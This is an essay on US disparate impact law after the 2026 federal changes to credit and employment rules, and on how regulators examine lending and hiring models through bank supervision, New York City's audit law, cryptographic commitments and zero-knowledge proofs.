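A court could reasonably accept or reject the first premise. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act's provision on home lending also allows disparate impact claims, although that provision has no phrase about effects either. The CFPB replies that the Court barely explained this part of its decision and that other provisions of the Act do mention effects. Critics also point to a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices and cited *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB answers that the text of a law outweighs reports about it.

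The CFPB also worries that disparate impact liability leads lenders to consider protected characteristics when they develop their policies. Opponents complained that the agency gave no example, but the search for less discriminatory models is a clear one, because racial gaps influence which model the lender chooses. The disagreement over whether this defeats or serves the purpose of the Act is the same dispute over disparate treatment and disparate impact.

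According to the National Consumer Law Center, the new rule still covers discrimination by proxy, where a lender intentionally uses neutral criteria in place of a protected characteristic. A bank would still break the law if it rejected applicants from a postcode to avoid Black borrowers, but not if its model learned the same pattern from old records without anyone intending it.

The CFPB also added restrictions on *special purpose credit programs*, which had let for-profit lenders design loans for groups that would otherwise have trouble getting credit. Lenders in these programs could ask about a shared characteristic such as race and consider it when deciding who was eligible. This was one of the few places where US credit law openly allowed lenders to use group data when making decisions.

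Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race, as they do with BISG, because other laws still make them responsible for disparities. One commenter predicted that the rule would hardly change how banks organise their compliance work.

### The Justice Department's opinion on employment

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 went further than the CFPB because it relied on the Constitution. The government may not discriminate by race or force private firms to do so. The office argues that if the law holds employers liable for unequal results, they will make decisions based on race to avoid being sued, and the government will have indirectly caused discrimination. It concludes that the law may use disparate impact only to find practices that were probably intentional discrimination.

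*Griggs* is an obstacle to this view, because the lower courts in that case had found no discriminatory intent. The office replies that Duke Power probably did intend to discriminate, because it had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test requirement on the day the Civil Rights Act took effect. That is a fair point, but the Supreme Court didn't base its decision on it. *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) offers the office better support, because the Court limited a voting rights law to cases where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The office expects the same reasoning to apply to employment.

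It would place three limits on disparate impact claims, and each would affect cases about AI models differently.

**Business necessity.** An employer would only need to show that its practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. A model trained to predict job performance would nearly always meet this standard, because training selects whatever predicts performance in the data. The office also presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures are related to the job. It rejects the 1978 guidelines' demand for detailed studies of whether a test predicts performance, and counts 34 essential items of documentation for one type of study. Such studies are less of a burden for models than for traditional tests, because developers normally measure how well a model predicts anyway.

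The plaintiff would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity. This is difficult with hiring records alone, but much easier if the plaintiff can test the model directly.

The plaintiff would have to prove that an alternative practice would serve the employer equally well, cost no more and produce a smaller disparity. Model multiplicity suggests that such alternatives often exist. But the office adds that the employer should win if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. Every measurement of accuracy has a margin of error, so an employer can nearly always find grounds to dispute an alternative's effectiveness.

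### What private and state claims remain

Neither federal change repeals a statute. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the opinion binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew two old documents three weeks later and that former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers. An employer that relied on the opinion could still lose in court, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and private plaintiffs can still sue.

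| Federal action | Whom it directs | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, from 21 July 2026 | Agencies and lenders that apply the regulation | Fair Housing Act claims, state laws, and the courts' power to read the credit law differently |
| Justice Department opinion, 9 June 2026 | The EEOC | The 1991 Act, private lawsuits, state laws and age claims |

The legal options of someone refused credit now depend on what the loan was for. Women disadvantaged by a bank's mortgage model can bring a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, but that act doesn't cover a woman who wanted a loan to buy a van. She could sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and ask the court to reject the CFPB's view that it doesn't allow disparate impact claims. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that courts, not agencies, have the last word on what a statute means. One federal appeals court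 has held that the credit act allows these claims, and others have assumed so without deciding. But the act also protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, so the bank might escape liability even if the court agreed with her.

Her other option is state law. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes that the new federal rule doesn't affect state disparate impact liability. In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states issued guidance in response to the federal changes. The guidance doesn't bind judges, but attorneys general enforce state law and don't answer to the Justice Department. A lender that operates nationally therefore still has good reason to measure its disparities.

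State disparate impact laws are more vulnerable to the constitutional argument than to the argument about the wording of the federal credit law. The CFPB's reading of that law has no bearing on a state statute with different wording, but the Constitution's equal protection guarantee binds the states directly. If the Supreme Court accepted the Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning, defendants would use the decision against state disparate impact laws too.

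### Colorado's two laws

Colorado went furthest towards regulating AI models for discrimination, then changed course. Its 2024 law required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of *algorithmic discrimination*, a term that covered unlawful differences in treatment or impact. Developers had to give deployers information about their systems, and most deployers had to assess each system's effects every year. Only the attorney general could enforce the law.

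The 2024 law also dealt with the conflict between treatment and impact. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded the use of a system solely for self-testing to identify, mitigate or prevent discrimination. A developer would not have broken the state law by running a model on group data to look for a gap, though no state can permit a company to break federal law.

These duties never took effect. Lawmakers postponed them from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced the law with one that centres on notice and review of consequential decisions, such as those about loans and jobs.

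Under the 2024 law, the bank and its software supplier would have had to look for foreseeable discrimination before the woman who wanted a van applied. The new approach concentrates on what happens to her application. Notice helps because applicants often don't know that a model was involved, and review can catch mistakes in an individual file. But a reviewer who reads one file at a time can't detect a gap between groups.

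Reviewing refusals on request also does little to close a gap in approval rates. At a cut-off of 80, the lender in the running example refuses 700 people from A and 800 from B. Suppose a tenth of those refused in each group ask for a review, and the reviewers approve a quarter of those requests. The lender makes about 18 more loans to A and 20 more to B, and the adverse impact ratio rises only from 0.67 to 0.69. The ratio could fall if people in group A were more likely to ask.

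The new approach has one legal advantage, which is that a bank can notify applicants and review their files without knowing anyone's race.

### Would the same attack reach rules on models?

Regulators have a stronger practical reason to examine models now that liability depends less on outcomes. If federal agencies no longer investigate unintended disparities after they occur, the best remaining chance to catch them is before the model is released. Testing the model also produces the evidence of causation that the Office of Legal Counsel demands.

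The office's legal objection is to any government pressure on firms to make choices because of race, so it still applies if the rule is moved to the model. A fixed limit on the gap in selection rates would be easier to attack than disparate impact law. In a disparate impact case, a lender with a ratio of 0.67 can defend its model by showing that the model serves a business need. Under a fixed limit, the lender has no defence and must change the ratio, most reliably by taking race into account. The office regards racial quotas as automatically unconstitutional, and a court that agreed might well see such a limit as a quota.

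A duty to search for less discriminatory models is safer because the firm can keep its model if it finds nothing as good. But the firm would still have to prefer one model over another because of its racial effect, so the duty's legality depends on the argument that designing a fair process in advance differs from throwing out results. A duty only to measure and report the gap is safer still. The office complains that the 1978 guidelines bring race into the evaluation of nearly every employment practice by making employers check for disparities. But it also accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, and producing those statistics requires measurement.

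The objection also depends on the protected characteristic. Courts examine government classifications by race most strictly, those by sex less so, and those by age or disability hardly at all. The office says its opinion doesn't address age claims, because disparate impact doesn't raise the same constitutional problems in age cases. A state could therefore limit the gap between older and younger applicants in a hiring model with much less legal risk than if it limited the gap between Black and white applicants.

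Rules that make models more accurate for everyone are the hardest to challenge. Suppose a bank gave all applicants in group B the same score and refused them, and a regulator then required lenders to consider every applicant's history of rent payments. If those records helped the bank identify the safer applicants in B, it could approve them. It would apply the same threshold to everyone and wouldn't need to refuse any good borrower from group A to make room. A challenger could still argue that the regulator chose rent payments with race in mind, but would struggle to find anyone who had been treated worse to balance the groups. Such a rule can't remove a gap in approval rates that comes from real differences in income or debt.

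## Examining firms before harm occurs

A duty to measure gaps between groups, or to search for a fairer model, achieves little unless somebody checks that firms comply. US employment law leaves most of the checking to the people who lost out. A rejected applicant complains to the EEOC, which investigates and then either sues the employer or sends the applicant a notice that allows her to sue. The agency almost never starts an investigation without a complaint. Bank regulators, by contrast, can inspect a lender's programme without a complaint or any suspicion of wrongdoing. They can tell the lender to correct a weakness and begin formal enforcement if it doesn't.

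This routine inspection, or *proactive oversight*, suits AI models because applicants rarely notice that a model has treated them unfairly. But fair lending supervision covers only firms that give credit, not companies that sell credit scores. So a bank that buys a score has to answer to examiners for a model it didn't build.

### What a bank shows its examiners

Fair lending examinations are confidential, so outsiders knew little about them until recently. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 people who work on fairness in US lending, each for up to an hour. They classed 11 mainly as engineers, 10 as outside specialists such as vendors, 7 as lawyers and 7 as regulators. To find participants, the researchers approached more than 100 people through their own contacts and referrals. One researcher labelled the themes in each transcript and another checked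 the labels.

The participants described broadly the same sequence of work before a bank releases a model:

1. The bank gives the model a risk rating. A model that approves loans or sets interest rates gets the deepest review, because its output directly affects customers.
2. Reviewers go through the inputs. They remove protected characteristics, ask whether each remaining input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and measure how closely it correlates with race or sex. Some banks keep red, yellow and green lists of inputs.
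3. If the model is risky enough, reviewers test its outputs for disparities between groups.
4. If they find a disparity that the bank considers large enough, they search for a less discriminatory algorithm.
5. If the bank still wants to release a model with a disparity, it writes a justification. This describes the model, its inputs, its performance and the test results, and explains why the bank accepted or rejected any alternatives.

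An examiner can then ask to see this record. The sequence follows the legal test for disparate impact quite closely, except that the bank completes the steps before anyone is denied a loan.

Banks vary most in how they do the third and fourth steps. Many calculate adverse impact ratios or standardised mean differences, using BISG to estimate race. BISG became common after the CFPB described it in a 2014 paper, which lenders took as permission to use it. Regulators never published a similar standard for how large a disparity may be. One engineer who had also worked as a regulator doubted that any two institutions tested and searched in exactly the same way.

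In one lawyer's example, a bank compares the model's predictions with each group's past default rate. If 6% of borrowers from group A and 9% from group B defaulted in the past, a model that predicts those rates counts as low risk. This test is weak because the bank's records cover only the people it approved, and because a model can match both averages while failing to identify the safest applicants in B.

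Most participants searched using *drop-one analysis*, in which the bank removes one input, retrains the model, measures the gap, puts the input back and tries the next. This works badly when several inputs carry the same information. Suppose a model uses both an applicant's postcode and her distance from the nearest branch, and either one largely reveals which group she belongs to. If the bank drops the postcode, the retrained model relies more on distance and the gap stays at 10 points. Dropping distance doesn't help either. Dropping both might cut the gap to 6 points, but drop-one analysis doesn't include that test. With 500 inputs, the bank would have to train 500 models to test dropping each input and 124,750 to test dropping each pair.

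A few institutions search much harder for fairer models. Some train thousands of candidate models with different designs. They then keep those that perform within 1% or 2% of the original model and pick the one with the smallest gap between groups.

### Examinations mattered more than lawsuits

Participants said their firms did this work mainly because of supervision, not private litigation. One bank lawyer said "we go through fair lending exams all the time" and explained that the bank searched for alternatives and documented the search more to avoid an unpleasant examination than because it worried about being sued.

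An invented example shows why that could be rational. Suppose a lender that skips the search has a 1-in-200 chance each year of losing a lawsuit that costs $10 million. It also faces an examination every second year that is certain to find the omission, which will then cost $500,000 to fix. Losing the lawsuit would cost 20 times as much, but because the examination is certain to find the problem, its expected cost is $250,000 a year, compared with $50,000 for the lawsuit.

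Every participant at an institution covered by fair lending law described a unit responsible for compliance. Firms not covered by such law don't reliably have one. One participant familiar with the insurance industry saw no regular bias testing there and didn't expect any unless the law required it.

The examiners' expectations also limited what banks did. Credit law protects several characteristics, including age and marital status, but one engineer said firms mostly tested for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that. Banks that had found an acceptable method were reluctant to replace it, even with a better one. Elicitation's *(Un)supervised*, a newsletter by one of the researchers, attributes this reluctance to the effort of asking a regulator to approve a new method and the risk of inviting closer scrutiny.

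### How fairness teams lose

A fair lending team usually only advises. Executives can decide that a less discriminatory model isn't worth the cost, release the original and accept the legal risk. Several participants said their firms' policies allowed this. The business side also has a large say in how much performance an alternative may lose, so it can rule out alternatives before anyone proposes them.

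Some firms accept no loss of performance. One common measure of performance is the *KS statistic*, the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the share of good borrowers who clear it and the share of future defaulters who do. If the best cut-off lets through 80% of the good borrowers and 30% of the defaulters, the KS is 0.50. One participant described modellers who would refuse an alternative because its KS was 0.49, 2% lower than the original's 0.50. The same participant complained that banks let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or even 5% as conditions change before they retrain it.

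The complaint is partly fair, because a bank may tolerate that decline when retraining is expensive, which is different from deliberately choosing a weaker model. But if a bank keeps using a model that has lost 2% of its performance, it can hardly claim that its business depends on that 2%.

Many banks also keep group data away from the people who build models, so that nobody puts race into a model. As a result, the builders can't see what they need to fix. One engineer said that when a model failed its disparity test, reviewers told the builders to change it but wouldn't show them the analysis, so builders and reviewers went back and forth over the problem. Another engineer left a company partly because of this arrangement.

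Some companies have found compromises. At one bank, builders can run an automatic tool that estimates a model's disparity without revealing anyone's race, but the bank limits the number of runs. Otherwise, a builder could adjust the model 150 times and roughly infer the hidden data from the results. The limit also reduces the risk of choosing a model that scored well by chance, as the best of 150 results probably did. At another company, lawyers allowed engineers to use group data to choose among finished models but not to train them.

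Fear of a disparate treatment claim also explains why firms still use drop-one analysis. Most participants believed that complex models need newer methods. Researchers have developed such methods, but they usually require group data during training. Firms considered them legally risky, and regulators never fully approved them. One engineer whose firm used adversarial training found it far more effective than dropping inputs.

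The last failure is harder to fix because it comes from supervision itself. Examiners mostly see documents, so firms produce them. The former regulator quoted above said many institutions want a "credible performance" of a search to show the examiner, not necessarily a better model. One bank lawyer's firm often skipped statistical tests for ordinary credit models because it was confident it could justify the models as common practice.

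A regulator could make the search harder to fake by setting the acceptable loss of performance and telling banks which changes to try, or by rerunning part of the search itself. Several participants wanted a number for that loss. But a list of approved methods might have excluded the firms that used the vague rules to experiment, and those firms ran some of the best searches in the study.

### What interviews can show about cause

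People who do a job are good sources on what their employer worries about. Their accounts are also specific and often unflattering, which makes it less likely that they were repeating their firms' official line. But this sample came through personal contacts, left out small institutions and state regulators, and probably over-represents people who care about fairness. Black, Bogen and colleagues also warn that the answers may be incomplete because of legal caution.

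Comparing banks with unregulated firms doesn't settle whether examiners make a difference. Banks have used statistical models for decades and already employ people to check them for financial reasons, so they would find fairness testing easier even without examiners.

The effect of examinations is even harder to separate from that of the liability behind them. The lawyer who cared more about examiners than lawsuits also said the firm wouldn't review its models at all without the legal risk. Another participant used news of other lenders' settlements to persuade colleagues to raise their standards. An examiner who asks about disparate impact is asking about a legal duty, and banks might ignore the question if the duty disappeared. So the interviews support the claim that examinations made an existing duty effective, but they give much less reason to think examinations would work without one.

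The researchers also did not measure whether supervised lenders treat borrowers more equally. The Elicitation article acknowledges that nobody knows how much discrimination there would have been under a different system. In a study of whether banks have fair lending teams, a bank with an excellent team could look like a success even if it always overruled that team.

### The federal retreat from supervision

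The researchers finished their interviews just before the US government gave up much of the system they describe. The CFPB ended most of its disparate impact review in a memo, saying it would no longer assess bias "based solely on statistical evidence". According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the agency told Congress in spring 2026 that it had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The change to Regulation B took effect only after that. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

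Later that month two bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, narrowed what their examiners may criticise. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reports that the new standards direct examiners to material financial risks and limit how far back they may look. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* adds that the regulators want examiners to focus less on process and documentation. Process and documentation are most of what fair lending teams produce, so examiners will have little left to examine if they apply this approach to fair lending.

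The main weakness of relying on supervision is that an agency needs years to build up examiners' expertise but can stop using that expertise by issuing a memo. Because examinations are confidential, the public may not notice.

States could replace some of the lost oversight. California's legislature has passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement of anti-discrimination law in lending and housing, according to *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026).

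The retreat also offers a way to check the interview study's main finding. Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact lawsuits under the Fair Housing Act, but federal agencies have largely stopped looking for disparate impact. If examinations drove lenders to test their models, mortgage lenders should now test less. Venable predicts instead that they will keep testing thoroughly because borrowers can still sue. It expects some other lenders to cut back, partly because a plaintiff could use the test results against them. One lawyer in the interview study similarly said that testing a model without a legal duty to do so can increase a firm's legal risk.

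Even this test wouldn't be conclusive. Mortgage lenders might keep their programmes because they expect a future administration to send the examiners back. But if they disbanded their teams while the threat of lawsuits stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that the examiners had mattered.

### New York City's published audits

New York City tried a different way to check models before harm occurs. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent audit of them every year. The auditor calculates selection rates and adverse impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must post the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

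| | Complaint to the EEOC | Bank examination | Local Law 144 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A worker or applicant complains | The regulator decides to examine | The law requires one every year |
| Who tests the model | Perhaps nobody before an investigation | The bank, and an examiner reviews its work | An auditor whom the employer hires |
| Does the public see the results? | Usually only if the case reaches court | No | Yes, if the employer posts them |
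| What happens if there is a large gap | The agency or the applicant may sue | The examiner can demand changes | The city law requires nothing more |

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for these audits in autumn 2023, as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its pages on two job sites.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
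|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, and the students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice an employer sends after someone applies. But a later search that didn't depend on students, reported in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick and colleagues, 2025), also found few audits. By November 2024, it had found only 44 reports, covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had audits that the researchers could find.

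The other employers may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives a model's score a weight of 40%, an interview 30% and a work sample 30% needs an audit. Another employer could use the same model with weights of 33%, 34% and 33% and not need one. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has set its weights to avoid the audit requirement, or uses no such tool. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. When they asked employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

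The law requires a test of the model's outputs, but whether an employer has this duty depends on how it reaches its decisions. This rule has the disadvantages of both approaches. Placing the duty on the software vendor would avoid the problem, but the city has no power over vendors based elsewhere.

The published results look suspiciously good. Of the 386 adverse impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for audits and then not posted them. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can legally post a ratio of 0.6, but doing so gives plaintiffs evidence. The fine for not posting is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a large discrimination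 case can cost much more.

Selective posting can hide most bad results. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 of their tools have a ratio below 0.8. If 90% of the employers with good results post them and only 5% of those with bad results do, the public will see 54 good audits and 2 bad ones, so a failure rate of 40% will look like one of under 4%. The reports also left out a fifth of all ratios, mostly those for indigenous groups, because the groups were too small.

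The city did little to find out what was missing. New York State's Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. All 32 companies had posted something, so neither review could identify employers that had ignored the law entirely.

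Accounts differ on whether the law let the department investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues say it did not. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report the Comptroller's view that the law allowed proactive enforcement and the department rarely used it. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including demonstrations of the tools and better handling of complaints. It refused to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to study why it received so few complaints, citing limited resources and saying it had seen no evidence of widespread violations. The lack of evidence is a poor argument because the department waits for complaints and fails to receive most of them.

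The department may have become more willing since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner who has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and who has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority.

Nobody reliably checks the results published under Local Law 144, and bank supervisors don't publish what their examiners find. A regulator could address both problems by examining firms routinely and publishing each model's adverse impact ratio, without revealing how the model works.

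### Is the tested model the one in use?

Whatever the test before release, a firm can submit a fair model and then use a different one. The more access examiners have, the harder this is to do.

| What the examiner gets | What the examiner can check | What the firm could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Which tests the firm ran and what it found | Describe a model it doesn't use |
| Query access | How the model scores real or invented applicants | Answer the examiner with a special version |
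| Weights and training data | The model itself, by rerunning the tests or the training | Use a different model with customers |
| A commitment and decision logs | Whether logged decisions came from the tested model | Leave decisions out of the log |
| A zero-knowledge proof | The same, without seeing the model | Start from false data |

Bank examiners can usually demand whatever records they need, but Local Law 144's auditors often can't. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, and Wright and colleagues point out that neither the employer nor its auditor normally has direct access to the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings.

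An examiner who holds a copy of the tested model can catch a substitute by replaying decisions. Suppose the bank secretly uses another model that gives a different answer for 2% of applicants. The examiner picks n past applications at random, runs them through the copy and compares the results with what the bank decided at the time. The chance of finding at least one mismatch is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

With 149 applications this is 95%, and with 230 it is 99%. So the check needs few applications, but the sample has to cover every place where the bank might behave differently. If the bank used the substitute only in one town, a national sample of 230 could easily miss it.

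### A commitment, step by step

The replay check assumes that the examiner's copy is genuine. If the examiner doesn't keep a copy, the bank could later produce a convenient one. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues propose to prevent this with a *cryptographic commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. A bank can seal its model in the envelope before using it, and can't change the contents afterwards without somebody noticing. For a lender, a simple version could work like this:

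1. The bank saves everything that turns an application into a recommendation in one file, M. This includes the weights, the steps that prepare the inputs, and the cut-off.
2. It picks a long random number, r, and keeps it secret.
3. It calculates c = H(r, M), where H is a *hash function*, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. It sends c to the regulator, which records the date.
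4. The examiner tests M at the bank's offices, calculates H(r, M) and confirms that it equals c.
5. The bank releases the model and logs the inputs and recommendation for each application. Every evening it sends the regulator a hash of that day's log.
6. A year later the examiner returns. The bank hands over M, r and the logs, and the examiner checks all of them against the hashes.
7. The examiner replays a random sample of the logged applications through M.

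If the bank changes even one weight, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that produces the same c. The random number keeps the model secret in the meantime. Without it, a competitor who knew the bank used one of a million possible scoring formulas could hash them all and see which matched.

The protocol shows that the bank used the model it committed to, but not that the model is fair. It also can't detect applications that the bank never logged. An examiner can look for those by asking a sample of real applicants for their decision letters and checking that each decision appears in the log. A bank that retrains its model every week has to send a new commitment each time, and somebody has to test each new version.

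M includes the cut-off, so the bank can't change it unnoticed. This partly answers Scantamburlo and colleagues' objection to judging a model by itself. The envelope doesn't cover loan officers' decisions to overrule the recommendation, but the log will record where the final decision differed.

### Proving fairness without showing the model

A firm may refuse to show its model, or the law may stop it from sharing its data. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the firm convince an examiner that a statement about the model is true without revealing anything else about it. For example, the firm could prove that the model in commitment c has a gap of less than five points on the data in commitment d.

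In one common approach, the firm breaks the whole calculation into simple additions and multiplications and encodes them in a *polynomial*, an expression such as 3x² + 2x + 1 but much longer. The examiner checks it at a random value of x. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than one million values. If the examiner chooses from about 2.3 billion billion values, a false polynomial has less than one chance in two trillion of passing. The firm adds random terms so that the answers don't reveal the weights.

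Such a proof can cover a model's training as well as the finished model. In *Confidential-PROFITT* (2023), Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues train decision trees with a limit on how much each branch may reveal about which group a person belongs to, then prove that the training respected the limit. On four standard datasets, including one on credit card defaults, a company could prove this to an auditor in under two minutes.

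Proving how a neural network was trained takes far more computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), by Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, reports that proving a single training step took 15 minutes for a network with 10 million weights, using 16 examples per step. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take 104 days. Checking the finished proof took only 0.13 seconds, however long the training had been, so the firm does nearly all of the computing. Many credit models are collections of decision trees and much smaller than this network, so lenders could probably start using proofs sooner than companies that train large neural networks.

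A model that is fair to the people in its training data may not be fair to new applicants, so the examiner should also ask for a proof about people whose data the firm didn't use in training. The group labels in the committed data may also be wrong, and cryptography can't correct them. An audit can mislead whenever the firm controls the evidence. Researchers who study air pollution have caught both regulated firms and their outside auditors reporting false data.

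An examiner who can legally demand a model can get most of the assurance cheaply from a commitment and a replayed sample. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful to people without that power, such as the auditor of a New York employer that rents its hiring tool. The vendor could prove its model's adverse impact ratios each year, and the auditor could check the proof in seconds without seeing the model or any applicant's file.

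## Checking decisions after deployment

A lender can prove that it uses the exact model it tested and still treat applicants unfairly. Suppose the lender in the running example sets its cut-off at 60. The model clears 600 applicants from group A and 540 from group B, for an adverse impact ratio of 0.90. Loan officers then refuse 90 of the cleared applicants from group B and none from group A. The selection rates become 60% and 45%, and the ratio falls to 0.75, which fails the four-fifths guideline. Retesting the model wouldn't explain the drop, because the model hasn't changed.

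### Can a prediction be unfair?

Scantamburlo and colleagues think it is a mistake to call a model fair or unfair at all. They reason like this:

1. Fairness concerns what happens to people.
2. A prediction does nothing to anyone until somebody acts on it.
3. People can act on the same prediction in different ways, some fair and some unfair.
4. So only the whole system, meaning the prediction together with the rule for using it, can be fair or unfair.

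Scantamburlo and colleagues apply this to COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to predict who will reoffend, and hold that its scores discriminated against nobody until judges used them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Premise 3 is easy to accept here. If a probation office used the same scores to decide whom to offer job training, the same errors would give extra help to Black defendants.

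Premise 2 is more open to dispute. Some philosophers think you can wrong a person just by what you believe about her, a debate that Scantamburlo and colleagues leave aside. But even if all the premises are true, they don't imply that testing a model is pointless. Regulators have good reason to test a car's brakes before anyone drives it, even though faulty brakes hurt nobody while the car is parked.

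Some defects in a model limit every decision made with it. If a model gives everyone in group B the same score, as in the earlier calibration example, no cut-off will pick out the safer applicants, so the lender can only approve all of them or none. Only the developer can fix that score, even though the lender is responsible for the decision.

The argument does show a weakness in fairness constraints on training. A developer who limits the gap in selection rates between groups has to assume a cut-off. If training closes the gap at a cut-off of 60 and the lender later moves to 80, the gap may return. Scantamburlo and colleagues point out that this kind of training works only if the decision-maker sets the rule in advance and gives up the freedom to change it.

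They expect most decision-makers to want that freedom, so they favour adjusting the decision rule after the model is finished. They cite proofs that giving each group its own cut-off is the most profitable way to meet several common fairness conditions. But where the law forbids separate cut-offs, as US employment law does for race and sex, the developer has to do much of the work of narrowing a gap.

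### Narayanan's broader objection

Narayanan (2025), a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that a model's statistical properties are only weakly connected to what happens to people.

Part of his case is that people judged by a useless tool are treated badly even if they are treated equally. Journalists tested a product that assesses job applicants from video and found that the same video scored much higher with a bookshelf added to the background. A tool that scored people at random would pass any test of selection rates, given enough applicants. Fairness measures also don't show whether someone accused of welfare fraud can appeal, or whether a court should jail people for crimes they haven't committed yet.

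These harms are serious, and they are reasons to check other things about a system while continuing to check for disparities. Narayanan would keep fairness measures as diagnostics, which can warn that a system may be discriminating, but would never impose them as constraints. Since someone has to test the model to get that warning, he disagrees with supporters of model-level rules mainly about what should happen when a model fails. A fixed limit would block its release, while Narayanan would want an investigation of the whole organisation that uses it.

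He also acknowledges some successes. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener after finding that it was biased against women, which suggests that a model's statistics do matter.

### Models with no fixed purpose

The objection is stronger for general-purpose AI, such as large language models, because a developer doesn't know whether a customer will use its model to rank job applicants or summarise medical records. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) conclude that "regulation should apply to systems, not just models". They would decide how closely to regulate a system based on how severe its harms could be, how many people it affects, who bears the harm, and whether people can avoid it.

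Trying to make a model fair for every purpose can backfire. Raman and colleagues give the example of old American property deeds with clauses that barred people of certain races from owning or living in a home. A model trained never to produce racist language might be useless for finding those clauses.

Fairness rules that apply to decisions would require less of the developer and more of the deployer. The developer would study how its training choices affect later uses and disclose which firms it supplies. The deployer would disclose what it uses the model for and test the model before and after release.

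A credit model is different because its developer knows from the start what it is for. Raman and colleagues accept that laws for a particular domain might set numerical limits on disparities, though they think such limits are impossible for general-purpose AI. So their proposal is compatible with a limit on a bank's credit model. If the bank builds that model on top of a language model, it makes sense to test the bank's whole product, including the cut-off and the instructions the bank gives the language model.

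### How people depart from a model's advice

The loan officers in the running example are invented, but real decision-makers often overrule algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time. That figure includes cases where they would have made the same decision without the tool, so the tool probably influenced fewer than 70% of their decisions.

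Overrides widen the gaps between groups in some studies but not in others. In a 2019 laboratory experiment by Green and Chen, participants predicted how risky defendants were, some after seeing an algorithm's advice and some without it. Those who saw the advice made more accurate predictions, though still worse than the algorithm's, and made fewer false positive errors about both Black and white defendants. But the advice affected high-risk defendants differently by race.

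*Man and machine* also describes a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac of judges who received algorithmic advice on sentencing. Age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the advice. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black defendants got longer ones. Narayanan cites the same study as evidence that judges often override the advice for good moral reasons, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. Both readings can be right, because the discretion that lets judges be lenient with young defendants also lets them be harsher on Black defendants.

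Human review can also narrow gaps. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection, where staff decide which families to investigate. The researchers observed staff decisions with and without an algorithm's help, and estimated what the algorithm would have decided alone. Staff using the algorithm produced smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status than the algorithm would have on its own. The algorithm alone would have led to more investigations, but the extra ones weren't associated with a greater reduction in harm. Comparisons with the algorithm alone are less certain than the observed results because nobody tried that policy.

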